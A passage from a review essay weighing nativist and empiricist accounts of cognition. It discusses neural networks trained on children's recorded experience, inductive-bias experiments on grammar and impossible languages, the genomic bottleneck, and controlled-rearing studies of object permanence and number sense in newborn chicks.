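Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on language as well as video. They used 61 hours of video of S between 6 and 25 months, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One part of the network represents frames and another represents utterances. Training makes the representations of a frame and the utterance that accompanied it more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Because balls are in view more often when someone says "ball", the network gradually links the word to pictures of balls.

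In the test, the network received a word and had to pick the matching picture from four. On 22 common categories from the boy's surroundings, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. A network trained on shuffled data, in which words no longer went with the right frames, scored 26.7 per cent. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, scored 66.7 per cent.

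The network did much worse with unfamiliar pictures of single objects on a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent, while CLIP scored 99.4. Adults said "hand" mainly when S was playing with sand, so the network mistakenly linked the word to sand.

The original test used frames from the same videos as the training data. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Vong and Lake (2026) repeated the test with separate videos of S, and a network still scored 57.1 per cent. They then trained networks on all three SAYCam children, using computer-generated transcripts. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51, 43 and 49 per cent. The lowest score was for the girl, whose parents often talked about things that were not in view. For objects on a white background, networks trained on S scored 36 to 37 per cent, while those trained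 on the girl or the other boy scored 30 per cent or less, only slightly better than chance.

Researchers disagree about whether children need built-in assumptions, such as that each object has only one name, to work out what words refer to. These networks show that a learner can start learning words without such assumptions, but not that children lack them. Vong and colleagues' network also learned differently from children in at least one respect. By their estimate, it could learn many words from ten to a hundred examples, whereas a child who already knows "dog" and "cat" can work out what "lemur" means on one occasion.

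The network also had an advantage because it received separate written words, while a child hears continuous speech. This advantage may not be essential. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), a review, reports that networks trained on images and recorded speech can find boundaries in speech without a dedicated mechanism.

### Hours of video and the age of the child

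The networks in the table below all trained on fewer hours of unique video than a five-month-old has spent awake. The table converts those hours into days of a child's life, again assuming 12 waking hours a day.

| Training video | Unique hours | Equivalent days | Age of the children recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, small tutorial sample | 128 | 11 | Not recorded by children |
| V-JEPA, SAYCam | 472 | 39 | 6–32 months |
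| V-JEPA, BabyView | up to 868 | 72 | 6–36 months |
| Orhan and Lake, child S | 194 | 16 | 6–30 months |
| Vong and colleagues, child S | 61 | 5 | 6–25 months |

The SAYCam and BabyView recordings begin at six months, but Baillargeon and her colleagues found evidence of object permanence at five months, and in 1987 she published a study of infants aged three and a half and four and a half months. By three and a half months, an infant has been awake for at most about 1,300 hours. The recordings also continue into the years when children walk around and play with toys. Even if a network learned object permanence from these recordings, a younger baby's view might not contain enough information to learn it. To test that, researchers would need recordings from the first few months of life.

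The ages match somewhat better for first words. Infants begin to connect words with objects at six to nine months, and by 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average. The recordings that Vong and colleagues used cover most of this period but only about 1 per cent of the boy's waking hours. The results therefore support the claim that a toddler could learn some words by association, but they can't show whether a nine-month-old learns its first words that way.

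Researchers would have to compare the order in which abilities appear in infants and networks, and the mistakes each makes, to find out whether they learn in a similar way. There are already reasons to expect differences. Orhan and Lake point out that children choose what to do and look at, which could make them better learners than a network that only receives recordings. They also note that the standard learning rule for deep networks is not biologically plausible. If the brain has to use a less powerful rule, a child may need more innate help than the network did.

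## What networks have built in before training

The networks trained on text and video are evidence against domain-specific innate structure only if they started without any. A transformer's design might favour the right rules of grammar even though nobody writes them into its weights. Dupre points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that engineers designed transformers to process language, and that the attention mechanisms in transformers link words that are far apart, as grammar often requires.

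Researchers can rarely tell from a network's design whether it has a particular inductive bias, so they test its behaviour. They train the network on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it on new cases where the rules give different answers. Its answers to those cases show which rule it is biased towards. This is a practical substitute for Warstadt and Bowman's formal measure.

### Two rules that fit the same data

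The best-known test of this kind concerns the question rule. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on an artificial fragment of English with a vocabulary of 75 words.

1. The network reads a statement, followed by a marker that tells it either to copy the statement or to turn it into a question.
2. In every training question, the main auxiliary is also the first one. "The newts do see my yak who does fly" becomes "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?" under either rule.
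3. Statements with a clause inside the subject, such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", appear in training only as sentences to copy.
4. After training, the researchers ask the network to turn statements of this kind into questions. A network that moves the main auxiliary begins with "do", and one that moves the first auxiliary begins with "don't".

The researchers scored only the first word of each output, because most networks garbled the rest. A second task tested whether a network's preference for rules based on sentence structure extended beyond the first task. The networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. A network that makes the verb agree with the subject, "zebra", would produce "swims", while one that makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", would produce "swim". In the training sentences, both rules gave the same verb.

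Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and update a running summary. The simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM update this summary in different ways. Some versions also had attention, which lets a network look back at earlier words, chosen by position or content. Another network was built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, which the researchers supplied. The table gives the median percentage of structural answers over 100 copies of each design.

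| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, attention by position | 43 | 0 |
| Simple, attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, no attention | 1 | 4 |
| GRU, attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| GRU, attention by content | 17 | 0 |
| LSTM, no attention | 2 | 4 |
| LSTM, attention by position | 5 | 0 |
| LSTM, attention by content | 1 | 0 |
| Tree-based | 99 | 94 |

Two of the recurrent networks usually moved the main auxiliary, but on the tense task they followed the nearest noun every time. A general preference for structure therefore did not lead them to the right question rule. Only the tree-based network chose the structural answer on both tasks, and it needed the correct trees. Its scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent when the researchers gave it trees that always branched to the right, regardless of the sentence's grammar.

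The trees gave the network an inductive bias toward the structural rule, but contrary evidence could override it. When McCoy and colleagues trained the same network on questions that clearly followed the wrong rule, it learned to move the first auxiliary. They concluded that a child's preference for structural rules probably depends on biases that refer explicitly to hierarchical structure. They allowed that a child might work out the trees from intonation or meaning, neither of which their networks had.

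These results help an empiricist in one way, because if a recurrent network with no general preference for structure learns a structural rule from ordinary text, the evidence for the rule must have come from the text. But the results also show how hard it is to guess a network's biases from its design. A GRU keeps the values in its summary between −1 and 1, while an LSTM does not limit all of its values this way. Adding that limit to the LSTM with attention by position raised its score on questions from 5 to 43 per cent, although the change has no obvious connection with grammar. Even copies of the simple network with attention by content scored anywhere from 17 to 90 per cent, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples.

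### Where transformers get a preference for structure

The first results for transformers, such as those in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), were similar. In 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers began to generalize by the structural rule if training continued long after they could fit the training examples. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to the training objective.

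A language model learns to predict every word from the words before it. Its error on a sequence of *n* words is:

L = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n

Here *sᵢ* is the word at position *i*. One training example consists of a statement, a marker and a question, 21 items in all. Language modelling adds up the error on all 21 items, while the earlier studies counted only the error on the question, which is the last 10.

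With the full sum, transformers chose the right first word about 75 per cent of the time on average, and some copies reached 100 per cent. Ahuja and colleagues tried four other objectives on the question task in networks of many sizes, and the best average was 60 per cent. When they trained a GRU as a language model, it also tended to follow the structural rule.

They suggest that the structural rule is simpler when a network has to predict whole sentences. Moving the first auxiliary is a simple rule by itself, but predicting every word also requires a network to capture how phrases fit together, and the structural rule can reuse that knowledge. To test this, they compared grammars using the Bayesian method Horning had used, which balances simplicity against fit. Transformers tended to generalise structurally when a hierarchical grammar scored better than a linear one, but not in a case where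 the linear grammar scored better.

This result supports empiricists more than the 2020 results do. The training objective is part of the starting state, but predicting what comes next is useful for video, music or weather as well as for sentences. A preference for grammatical structure can therefore come from something not specific to grammar. However, these networks went through 100,000 artificial examples 24 times, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much speech a child would need.

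The networks also learned more than one rule. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected parts of a half-trained network that gave the structural answer only 30 per cent of the time. Depending on which parts they switched off, the remaining network gave that answer either every time or never. They could still find both kinds of subnetwork late in training, so a score of 75 per cent may reflect two competing solutions inside one network.

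DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, built a preference for nesting into the architecture by giving transformers a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. In "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", a reader has to set "the newts" aside, process the clause about flying and then return to the newts. A stack suits this kind of task, but the researchers supplied no syntax trees, and the network had to learn what to store.

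The best of these networks produced the entire question correctly 32 per cent of the time, while most earlier networks had scored close to zero on this stricter test. McCoy and colleagues' tree-based network had scored 69 per cent, but it was given the correct trees. On a version of the tense task, even the best network with a stack still tended to match the verb to the nearest noun.

It is debatable whether a stack counts as structure specific to language. Linguists use stacks to analyse sentences, but programmers also use them for arithmetic and for tasks that interrupt other tasks. If a child's brain contained something like a stack, a nativist about grammar would still have to show that it served grammar in particular.

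A network can also learn a bias toward structural rules from earlier training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes experiments in which Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen trained transformers on Wikipedia or on speech to children before training them on the question task. After enough training on natural language, the networks applied the structural rule. Because they had learned this bias, it isn't evidence about their starting state.

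Such a learned bias may also be narrower than an innate one. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one language with clear evidence that verbs agree with their subjects rather than with the nearest noun. They then trained the networks on English text without that evidence and tested them on English. On the main test, where guessing scores 50 per cent, evidence from German raised the score from 52.8 to 54.5 per cent, and evidence from Japanese raised it from 51.2 to 51.8 per cent.

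When both stages used English, the score rose from 56.0 to 61.5. But this benefit disappeared when the researchers recoded the words so that the two stages shared no vocabulary. The networks had apparently learned facts about particular words more than a general principle that sentences have structure. The innate bias Chomsky proposed would apply to any language a child heard.

### Languages that no human speaks

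Biases also show in what a learner finds difficult. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering about 100 million words of English from the BabyLM contest and training GPT-2 on each version. The alterations were of three kinds:

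- **Shuffling.** The words of each sentence appear in a new order. In one version, the order is random every time. In another, it is fixed for each sentence length, so all seven-word sentences undergo the same rearrangement.
- **Reversal.** All of the sentence runs backwards, or only the part after a marker placed at random.
- **Hopping.** The marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural appears four words after the verb, so a speaker would have to count. In the comparison language, it comes immediately after the verb.

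They measured learning by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on unaltered English, or on the version closest to it, throughout training. The gap was large for the full shuffles, much smaller for reversal and very small for hopping. In a closer test of the hopping languages, GPT-2 learned to count four words, but it predicted the marker less confidently than when the marker followed the verb directly.

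Kallini and colleagues attribute these preferences to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict one another to appear close together. Real languages have this property, and it helps a model that predicts each word from the preceding ones.

Bowers and Mitchell object that any learner would find the hardest languages harder than English. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a separate fixed shuffle for each sentence length in effect requires learning many random languages at once. Languages with a simple rule of a kind no human language uses matter more for Chomsky's claim, and GPT-2 learned several of those almost as easily as English.

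Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the impossible version about as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Perplexity differed more between real languages than between a language and its impossible versions, so no perplexity threshold would separate the possible languages from the impossible ones.

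The linguist Tim Hunter found a different problem, which *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also discusses. Chomsky claims that human rules depend on phrases, but Kallini and colleagues did not compare a counting rule with a rule based on phrases. Placing a marker right after the verb requires no knowledge of phrases. GPT-2's preference for that language could therefore be a preference for short distances between the verb and its marker.

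Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that GPT-2 learned English more easily than reversed English, while LSTMs showed hardly any difference. The preference may depend on the architecture, but the result may also be due to chance, because Wang and Ma trained only one network for each condition.

Together, these studies show that GPT-2 learns badly scrambled language less easily than real language, but not that it shares the human preferences linguists care about most. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, describe the results of an earlier paper by Ziv and others as mixed, and argue that both matches and mismatches between models and people are useful. They propose weakening GPT-2's memory, which is in effect perfect for long stretches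 of text, to see whether a more human memory would make the model's preferences more human too.

Dupre notes that human-like biases make a model a better stand-in for a child, but weaker evidence that a child could learn without those biases. The evidence is not weakened if the biases come from something general, such as a preference for short distances.

The tension affects critics of language models too. Bowers and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the innate biases that help children learn. If so, the models are poor theories of how children learn, but anything they learn from a child's amount of data is stronger evidence that those biases aren't needed to learn it.

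### Building knowledge in

Researchers can also deliberately add structure to a network and see how much it helps. In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind did this for intuitive physics. Their model, PLATO, represented a scene as separate objects, tracked each one over time and predicted how they would move and interact. The researchers trained it on simulated videos of moving objects, then tested it on matched possible and impossible events like those psychologists show to infants.

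PLATO's prediction error was reliably higher for the impossible events in all five categories tested, including objects that vanished and objects that passed through each other. The effect remained after training on only 28 hours of video. Comparison models that did not divide the scene into objects did far worse. But PLATO was given an outline of each object, so it did not have to find the objects itself.

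This result fits Spelke's view that infants start with a system for representing objects and learn further details about them. But it shows only that object-based coding helped a particular kind of network with a particular amount of training. V-JEPA later learned to predict that objects persist without any such coding, although it had far more training and did poorly on tests of solidity. To establish that the coding was necessary, Piloto and colleagues would have had to show that no network could succeed without it.

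The same limit applies to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind described its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as learning Go "tabula rasa", from a blank slate, because it studied no human games. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, listed what the programmers had in fact supplied:

- a procedure for searching through possible moves and replies
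- the rules of the game and the layout of the board
- convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern wherever it occurs on the board
- for Go, the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original, which they left out for chess because it would be false

DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had none of these except the convolutional layers. Marcus infers that AlphaZero owes part of its strength to the additional structure, which is very plausible. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and did not report its failure, but he offers no evidence. Such a failure would not show that all of the additions were necessary. In 2020, DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three games even though it had to learn how moves change the position. It did keep the search procedure.

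A researcher can also put a bias into a network's initial weights. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did so with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow simple rules. The procedure has two loops:

1. Draw a language at random from the prior.
2. Let the network learn from a few examples of that language.
3. Test it on further examples, and adjust its *initial* weights so that it would have learned better.
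4. Repeat with another language, many thousands of times.

The resulting network's starting weights make it quick to learn languages that the prior favours. It learned new formal languages from very few examples, which ordinary networks struggle to do. When McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on several million words of speech to children, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network.

Bowers has replied that the distilled prior does not make the network much more data-efficient, and Bowers and Mitchell treat this as further evidence that such models lack what children have. The small benefit counts against the idea that this particular prior explains how children learn so fast, but not against innate priors in general, because a different one might help more. It also does not show that children lack this prior.

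### A sense of number without training

A network can have abilities that nobody designed into it. Many animals can tell roughly which of two groups has more dots, and some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder looked for similar units in a network trained to name the objects in photographs. Almost 10 per cent of the units in its last processing layer responded most to a particular number of dots, although the training had nothing to do with number.

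In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in an untrained network with random weights. The earlier result, which looked like number sense emerging from general visual experience, may therefore not have depended on that experience. Kim and colleagues traced the effect to simpler units whose response steadily rises or falls as dots are added. A random mixture of these units will sometimes respond most to a number in between.

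Alberto Testolin, Will Zou and James McClelland reported something similar in 2020 with a different kind of network. Even before training, its activity somewhat distinguished larger from smaller numbers of dots. Training on images then gradually sharpened the distinction, much as children's judgements of number become more precise with age.

These untrained networks' sensitivity to number is innate in the sense that they did not learn it. But nothing in them is dedicated to number, so the sensitivity is not innate in the domain-specific sense that nativists defend. The same could be true of a newborn animal that can distinguish numbers. Its ability does not by itself show that a system evolved for that purpose, because almost any visual system might have a crude sensitivity to number.

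A unit that responds most to five dots does not by itself allow a network to choose the larger group. Researchers usually train a simple classifier to read the answer from many units, and an animal that chose the larger group without training would need something equivalent to that classifier. Untrained networks therefore explain where the information could come from, but not how an animal uses it.

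### Whether training stands for learning or evolution

So far, a network's training has stood for an individual's experience, and its starting state for the individual's innate endowment. Zador (2019) challenges this comparison in *A critique of pure learning*. Animals learn during their lives, but their brains also reflect hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. A network with random initial weights has no such history, so its training has to supply what animals get from both evolution and learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for such training as "supervised learning".

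Zador argues from how much animals can do with little or no experience. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they are born. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms.

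The genome cannot contain a complete wiring diagram of a large brain. Zador's calculation for humans runs as follows:

- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
- Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.
- A full list of connections would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.
- The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth two bits, or 6 × 10⁹ bits in all.

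A list of every connection in the human brain would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the human genome. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has room to specify every connection. A mammal's genome only has room for wiring rules, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours". Zador calls this limit the **genomic bottleneck**.

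Elman used a similar calculation to argue against detailed innate knowledge. Zador concludes almost the opposite, that evolution has found compact rules that build useful circuits. He suggests that the limit is beneficial, since short rules are more likely to work in new situations.

In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether this could work. They gave every unit in a network a short binary label. A second, much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two units and output the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the small network so that the large one it generated would perform well from the start.

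For example, connecting every unit in one layer of 1,000 to every unit in another layer of the same size takes a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to label each unit in a layer, so the small network needs 20 inputs to identify a pair. With 30 units in its middle layer and one output, it has 661 adjustable numbers and generates about 1,500 times as many weights.

Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. On harder tasks, the compressed starting point also helped a network learn something new. This is an existence proof on the nativist side. It undermines the argument that a genome is too small to hold a complex competence, just as a successful blank network undermines the argument that experience is too poor to teach one. The result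 does not show that any animal's genome holds a particular competence. They also used ordinary training to find good weights, whereas natural selection depends on how many offspring survive.

If training partly represents evolution, a network's success may show how an innate competence could have arisen, rather than that an individual could learn it. This interpretation may fit better when a network needs thousands of times more data than a child hears, but it is unnecessary if the network learns from no more than a child hears.

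What evolution could have built in also depends on the subject matter. Zador's example is a fruit-eating animal, which may have an innate tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are. Objects have continued to exist when hidden throughout the history of life, so evolution had ample opportunity to build in the expectation that they will. Our ancestors heard no English until very recently. Evolution could have supplied a general preference for structured sentences, but a network that learns English verbs and auxiliaries is learning something that each child also has to learn in its own lifetime.

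Some training may correspond to neither evolution nor ordinary experience. Before a mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas and travel to the brain, where they help organise the visual system. In 2008, Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field simulated such patterns and applied to them a learning rule that vision researchers normally apply to photographs. The simulated neurons came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Albert, Schnabel and Field called this "innate learning", because the rule that operates on the waves before birth could also operate on what the animal sees after birth.

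Benjamin Cappell and colleagues (2023) pretrained modern image networks on simulated retinal waves and obtained similar edge detectors. The pretraining also helped the networks learn from real images later, about as much as a standard pretraining method did. The waves contain edges and movement, but neither study suggests that a network could learn about hidden objects or number from them.

Edge detectors that develop from retinal waves are innate by the definition used here, because the animal does not acquire them from its environment. But they develop through a learning rule, so learning may already have shaped an animal's visual system before the animal has seen any light. The fact that a network needs training to develop an ability therefore does not show that an animal needs to see anything to develop the same one.

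## Newborn animals raised with controlled experience

The most direct way to find out whether an animal learns a competence from some experience is to raise the animal without that experience. If the competence appears anyway, the animal did not need the experience to develop it. These experiments bear directly on claims about where a competence comes from because they examine what members of one species actually do, whereas trained networks show what some learner can acquire.

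The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues used this method in the 1950s to study depth perception. They built a "visual cliff", a raised platform with a shallow step down on one side and a deep drop on the other, and laid glass over both sides so that the animals couldn't fall. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, reports that rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they were in the light, while cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first and began to avoid the deep side after a few days. By then the cats had crossed the glass safely many times, which should have taught them that the deep side was harmless. They needed time in the light for their vision to improve, but they can't have learned to avoid the drop from its consequences.

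### Chicks in virtual worlds

Researchers cannot ethically raise human infants this way. Newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, and they could learn much about objects by watching that parent. Chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so they can be raised without a parent. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally the mother hen, and trying to stay near it. A researcher can therefore hide the object and record where the chick goes, without training it first.

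Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, describe an automated version of the method:

1. The eggs incubate in darkness, so the chick sees nothing through the shell.
2. Researchers wearing night-vision goggles carry each chick in the dark to a chamber of its own, 66 centimetres long and 42 wide.
3. Two opposite walls of the chamber are computer monitors. The chamber contains no solid objects, and even the food is loose grain, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape.
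4. In the input phase, the monitors show the only object that the chick has ever seen, and the chick imprints on it.
5. In the test phase, a camera in the ceiling records the chick's position nine times a second, and software adds up the time it spends in each part of the chamber.

A computer runs and scores the trials, so the researchers cannot accidentally influence the result. Matsushima (2025), in *Is ‘number sense’ a sense?*, recalls the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to answer arithmetic questions by knocking its hoof. Its owner was unconsciously cueing it when the number of knocks was right.

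### Searching for a hidden object

*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used these chambers. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent their first four days with a red, three-lobed object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room, so they never saw one object pass behind another.

Testing began on the fifth day. The object appeared at the far end of the chamber, and when the chick approached it, two screens rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of the object. In half of the conditions, the object moved behind one screen. In the other half, a screen slid to the middle, covered the object and carried it back to the side, so the chick had to work out the object's position from the screen's movement. The object then stayed out of sight for two minutes while the software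 measured how long the chick spent near each screen. Each chick completed 1,351 trials on average.

In the second experiment, eight other chicks saw an object hidden thousands of times during their first four days. Four lived in a natural world, where the object went behind one screen and was still there when the screens dropped. Four lived in an unnatural world, where the object went behind one screen but always turned up behind the other. The two worlds were equally predictable. The screens never dropped during the tests, so the chicks could not learn anything new about where the object had gone.

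The chicks in both worlds spent more time near the screen that the object had gone behind. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's *d*:

d = (average preference − chance) / standard deviation across chicks

| What the chicks had seen | Test | Chicks | d, full two minutes | d, first minute | Chicks with a reliable preference in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | Object moves behind a screen | 8 | 2.31 | 2.93 | 8 |
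| No hiding | Screen carries the object aside | 8 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 7 |
| Natural hiding | Object moves behind a screen | 4 | 2.29 | 5.59 | 4 |
| Unnatural hiding | Object moves behind a screen | 4 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4 |

These values are far above 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call a large *d*. Each chick's score is an average over hundreds of trials, which removes most of the random variation and makes *d* larger. The values therefore show that the chicks behaved consistently, not that they spent nearly all their time at the right screen. Their preference also faded during the second minute.

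Each group had only four chicks, and for the unnatural world the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average preference runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 times the measured value. The data are good evidence that chicks from that world did not learn to search behind the opposite screen, because all four reliably did the reverse. They are much weaker evidence that chicks from the two worlds behaved almost identically, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

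The chicks might also have failed to learn the unnatural rule because they are poor at learning sequences of any kind. *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability* tried to reproduce an earlier finding that newborn chicks learn which shapes tend to follow which. It collected over 250 times more data per chick than the earlier study, and none of the chicks showed the ability. If chicks rarely learn such patterns, their behaviour in the unnatural world is weaker evidence of how firmly they expect objects to persist.

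A simpler explanation of the second experiment is that the chicks went to where they had last seen the object. This tendency would be unlearned, since it never led to the object in the unnatural world, but it would not require any idea that the object still exists. It explains the first experiment less easily. When a screen carried the object aside, the chicks had last seen the object in the middle, but seven of the eight went to the correct side. They may have been following the screen that had covered the object, which is close to what researchers mean by object permanence. The chicks in the second experiment never took this harder test.

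### Learnable but not learned

V-JEPA, the video network that Garrido and colleagues tested, learned from ordinary videos to predict that hidden objects persist. The chicks in the first experiment searched for a hidden object even though they had never seen anything hidden. Object permanence can therefore be learned from watching objects disappear and reappear, but chicks do not learn it that way.

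Even a network that learned object permanence perfectly from as much visual experience as a chick gets would barely weaken the nativist case about chicks, because that case rests on what chicks do without the relevant experience. The earlier calculation gave a similar result when other evidence for innateness was strong.

The chick results are less informative about human infants. Birds and mammals process what they see with similar neural circuits, and objects have behaved the same way throughout the evolution of both, which are reasons to expect some similarity. Spelke argues that an ability found in distantly related animals probably came from a common ancestor. But a chick has to follow its mother within days, while a human infant cannot move around by itself for months and has more time to learn. Moore and Lewkowicz add that related structures can differ in important ways, as a bird's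 wing differs from a human arm.

Research with human newborns gives nativists some support. In experiments by Philip Kellman and Spelke, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind another object. When the visible ends moved together, the infants treated the rod as one connected object. Newborns do the same, but only if the rod moves in rapid jumps, as if under a strobe light. Spelke takes this as a sign that they rely on the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure beneath the cortex. Because the rod was partly visible, these experiments do not establish that newborns expect a completely hidden object to persist.

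### What the chicks had seen

The chicks had never seen anything hidden, but they had watched an object move smoothly for four days before the first test. Seeing smooth motion seems to matter for developing object permanence. Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, also found that chicks developed object permanence without seeing anything hidden, but chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place did not develop it.

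This failure has two possible explanations. Chicks may learn from visible motion that objects follow continuous paths and then apply this to objects they can't see. Or they may hatch with an expectation that objects persist, which strange visual input disrupts, much as rearing in darkness can damage an animal's sight without showing that the animal learned to see. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to test chicks that had never seen a moving object. This would be difficult because the test depends on the chick's attachment to an object it has imprinted on, although that object could be stationary.

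Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. Their experiments show that chicks don't need to see objects disappear and reappear to develop object permanence, but they don't establish that it develops before hatching, since every chick had been watching an object for days. Wood and colleagues also say that experience of objects moving slowly along continuous paths is essential for object permanence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is complete at hatching.

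Object recognition depends on experience too. For *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised 11 chicks with a realistic virtual object and 12 with a moving line drawing of one. They then tested whether each chick preferred its own object, seen from various angles, to an unfamiliar one. The chicks raised with the realistic object reliably preferred it (*d* = 2.94). Those raised with line drawings were not reliably better than chance as a group (*d* = 0.44), despite more than 100 hours of experience, and only four of the 12 succeeded individually.

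But chicks can sometimes recognise an object after very limited visual experience. In the 2015 experiment, ten chicks saw only three still images of an object, from angles 15 degrees apart, changing abruptly once a second. When tested with the object shown from many new angles, they spent more time with it than with an unfamiliar one on 59 per cent of trials. A newborn can evidently generalise far beyond what it has seen, but it needs suitable visual experience to do so.

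### Learning before the first light

Wood and colleagues suggest how an expectation about objects could develop inside the egg. The waves that cross the retina before an animal can see resemble moving objects, because each is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. Many neurons follow a learning rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which changes the connection between two neurons according to the order and timing of their firing. Through this rule, the visual system could learn from the waves to expect continuity. A critical period might then end, fixing the expectation before the chick sees anything that contradicts it.

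This is a hypothesis because the researchers did not record or alter the waves, and the networks trained on simulated waves learned only to detect edges.

If the hypothesis is right, object permanence is innate in the same sense as edge detectors that develop from retinal waves, because the animal does not learn it from its environment. Samuels's definition excludes traits acquired through psychological processes, so whether object permanence counts as innate under it depends on whether learning from retinal waves is a psychological process or merely a biological one.

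Domain specificity is also open to dispute. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a general rule that works in many parts of the brain, so an empiricist could say that a general learner acquires object permanence from unusual data. A nativist could reply that evolution shaped the waves so that the visual system would learn about objects from them. The data would then be domain-specific even though the learning rule is general, a possibility the usual contrast between innate knowledge and general learning leaves out.

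### Number

In *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) showed flashing dots to newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. The number of dots either stayed the same or changed by a factor of three. The dots' size, density, total outline length and covered area varied at random, so the chicks could not rely on any one of them. They still distinguished the displays by number. Activity in several brain regions, measured by the expression of a gene that neurons switch on when active, also differed between chicks that saw a fixed number and those that saw a changing one.

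In *Is there an innate sense of number in the brain?*, Lorenzi, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2025) review this work together with recordings, from newborn chicks and zebrafish, of neurons that respond to particular numbers. They conclude that the sense of number is innate and needs no "specific instructive experience", meaning experience that could teach an animal about number.

Experience that isn't instructive can still have an effect. Matsushima discusses experiments by Rosa Rugani and colleagues in which light reaching the egg affected chicks' number sense and their mental number line, the tendency to associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Light shining through a shell contains no information about number, but it may influence how the two halves of the brain specialise. A competence can therefore depend on an experience without being learned from it.

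The evidence that number sense is unlearned is fairly strong, but an unlearned ability need not be domain-specific. Many animals' visual systems represent images by how coarsely or finely brightness varies across them, and *Innate numerosity perception and its roots in early vision* (2025) proposes that number sense comes from this. Number sense would then be a by-product of ordinary vision. The number-selective units in untrained networks make this more plausible. The chicks' ability would still be innate, but empiricists could accept it because they already accept innate senses.

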